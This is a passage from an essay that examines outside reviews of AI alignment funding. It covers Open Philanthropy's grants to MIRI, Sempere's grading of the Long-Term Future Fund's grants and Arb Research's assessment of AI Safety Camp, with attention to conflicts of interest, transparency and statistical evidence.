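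Open Philanthropy expected to do a deeper reassessment after two years and described what it would probably need to see, such as a stronger case for the agenda's relevance or impressive results in machine learning. In 2017, before the two years were up, it increased MIRI's funding to $1.25 million a year for three years, a total of $3.75 million.

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. It had received a very positive review of the logical induction work from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation. It had also made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. On balance, its technical advisers' views still left it skeptical of the value of MIRI's research.

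One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence if a funder has consulted many. Open Philanthropy said it had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's research, but it didn't say how many people it had asked. With the invented figures above, ten independent readers would include at least one enthusiast 65 percent of the time if MIRI had made little progress and 89 percent of the time if it had made a lot. Learning only that at least one of the ten was enthusiastic would raise the funder's confidence from 50 to 58 percent, instead of 67.

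In fairness, the new review covered a finished paper on a result that MIRI considered much better than its earlier ones. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not generally make such a grant based on one review. Still, the public can check much less of this decision than of the first. Open Philanthropy named its advisers and released nine reviews for the $500,000 grant, while its announcement of the new grant, which was seven and a half times as large, summarized the opinion of one unnamed person.

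The grant did include a different kind of check, because Open Philanthropy aimed to supply only about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the increase depended on raising the other half elsewhere. This rule gives other donors a say, but it adds little independent judgment if they mainly follow the largest funder.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the grant's investigator. There does not seem to be a second set of published expert reviews like those of 2016. Open Philanthropy's page on the 2016 grant still lists a plan to publish its detailed reasoning about MIRI's agenda. Readers can therefore examine the reviews of individual papers but not the full argument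 about relevance, which mattered more to the decision.

The 2016 advisers made one prediction that somebody could revisit. They strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That condition now looks more likely to hold, because deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI since 2016. Testing the prediction itself would still require judging whether MIRI's theory would help to make such systems safe.

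### Sempere's grades for the Long-Term Future Fund

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) covers a whole set of grants, so it is closer to a program review than an evaluation of MIRI alone. The grants came from two rounds, November 2018 and April 2019, so grantees had had about two years to produce something. It is only partly a review of alignment research, because the grants also funded community projects and videos.

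The April round was also unusual. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 after applications had closed, and reopened them for two weeks. It gave $875,150 to 21 grantees.

Ozzie Gooen, who was exploring with Sempere whether such projects could have more evaluations, suggested the review. The fund did not commission it. Sempere did the work alone, running a quick search for each grantee on Google and two online forums and making a few follow-up enquiries.

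| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere summarized this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent. That is about right for the money, since 41 percent of it went to grants that did at least as well as expected. By number of grants, the share is 48 percent, and it would be 74 percent if all six grants with unknown outcomes had gone well. Those six received more than a third of the money, and a lack of public results does not mean that they failed. When Sempere followed up on some grantees, they turned out to have done work but not published it, or to have put it somewhere hard to find. The fund could have narrowed the range considerably by asking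 the six for a short report.

The grades also depend on what the reviewer expected, so a modest project can get a better grade than a valuable one. Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, did better than expected because his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere acknowledged that this doesn't show whether the videos produced any researchers or donors. The grade for a community center in Moscow, which received $50,000, relied heavily on the organizer's own account.

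Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. In some cases, people had shared personal information without expecting that Sempere might later evaluate them. That kind of conflict is easy to miss because it involves no shared employer, money or publication, and it is probably common in a field whose members know each other socially. The exclusions removed about a fifth of the money from the review, a large loss that a second reviewer could have prevented by grading those five grants.

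Only the totals and two of the individual assessments are public. Sempere showed a full version to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He withheld the rest because a bad grade could hurt people who had taken a sensible risk, especially if the grade was wrong. This is a reasonable concern about grants to individuals, but without the assessments, outsiders can't tell whether the grades were fair. Releasing them without names would not help much, because readers could identify many projects from their descriptions.

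A few contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post alignment work, instead reviewed other people's posts in public, because they thought openly published work deserved open discussion. When a reader objected that this could distress authors and discourage them from writing, one of the reviewers agreed that they should at least notify authors in advance. Public reviews let anyone, including the author, correct the reviewer. But they deal with single posts, so they can't show how well a funder spent its money.

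### AI Safety Camp and its alumni

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a mentor for a few weeks of research. Its organizers commissioned an assessment from the research firm Arb Research. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) mainly estimated how many people became alignment researchers because of the camp.

Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment on the draft. Holton and Yagudin disclosed all this at the top of the report, apparently in an edit after publication. Arb also had a small tie to Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which recommended a $5,000 grant for Arb to update its survey of AI safety agendas.

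Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 participants in three camps. Twenty-one first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding people with earlier research experience in related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction. Holton was 70 percent confident that the camp's true rate was 5 to 10 percent. At that rate, the cost would be roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, or $6,000 to $60,000 with the most extreme assumptions.

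If eight of 101 participants changed careers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 4 to 15 percent. A bigger uncertainty is whether those eight would have entered the field anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help answer this, if the organizers kept their records.

A survey asked participants directly about the camp's influence, but only 24 of about 249 replied. Four of them thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. Elsewhere the report gives the number as five and presents one of them, Leech, as a typical example of the researchers the camp produced. Leech co-founded the reviewing firm, and he is one of a handful of people whose testimony supports the program. Disclosure lets readers notice this, but leaving him out of the survey results would have been better.

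The conflict probably affected the main estimate less, because anyone can count publications. Holton and Yagudin said the quality of the participants' research was too difficult to assess, and they assumed that more safety research is good. The assessment is thus a useful estimate of what a recruit costs, but a funder would still need specialists to judge whether the recruits do good work.

### Who chose the reviewers, and who checked them

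The table compares the four cases in which a reviewer judged an organization, a program or a set of grants.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Ties disclosed | Verdict published | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy on MIRI, 2016 | The funder | Advisers' names and one possible collaboration; external reviewers anonymous | Yes, with nine reviews but not the full reasoning | A new review within about a year, of newer work |
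| Open Philanthropy on MIRI, 2017 | The funder | No name or ties given for the new reviewer | Summary only | None found |
| Sempere on the Long-Term Future Fund | Sempere, at Gooen's suggestion | Five grants excluded, without naming them | Totals and two examples | None found |
| Holton and Yagudin on AI Safety Camp | The camp's organizers | Yes, in detail | Yes | None found |

Open Philanthropy chose its own reviewers, but in 2016 it had less reason to want a favorable verdict than an agency reviewing its own program does. It had not yet made a grant to MIRI, so a bad review would not have embarrassed it. By 2017 it was judging an organization it already supported, which put it closer to the position of an NSF directorate.

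None of these reviewers compared the funded work with applications the same funder had rejected, which a COV would also read. Sempere, the only one to examine a funder's choices as a group, had mostly public information and saw only the work that was funded.

Alignment research appears to have no standing body like a COV, and no outside review from 2025 or 2026 seems to match the technical depth of the 2016 review. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a government-backed research fund launched in 2025, could set up such a body before its first projects finish. The Long-Term Future Fund could be reviewed sooner. Now that it has closed, a panel with access to its files could examine every decision it made, including rejections. Its former grantees also no longer depend on it for money, though some will be applying to its replacement.
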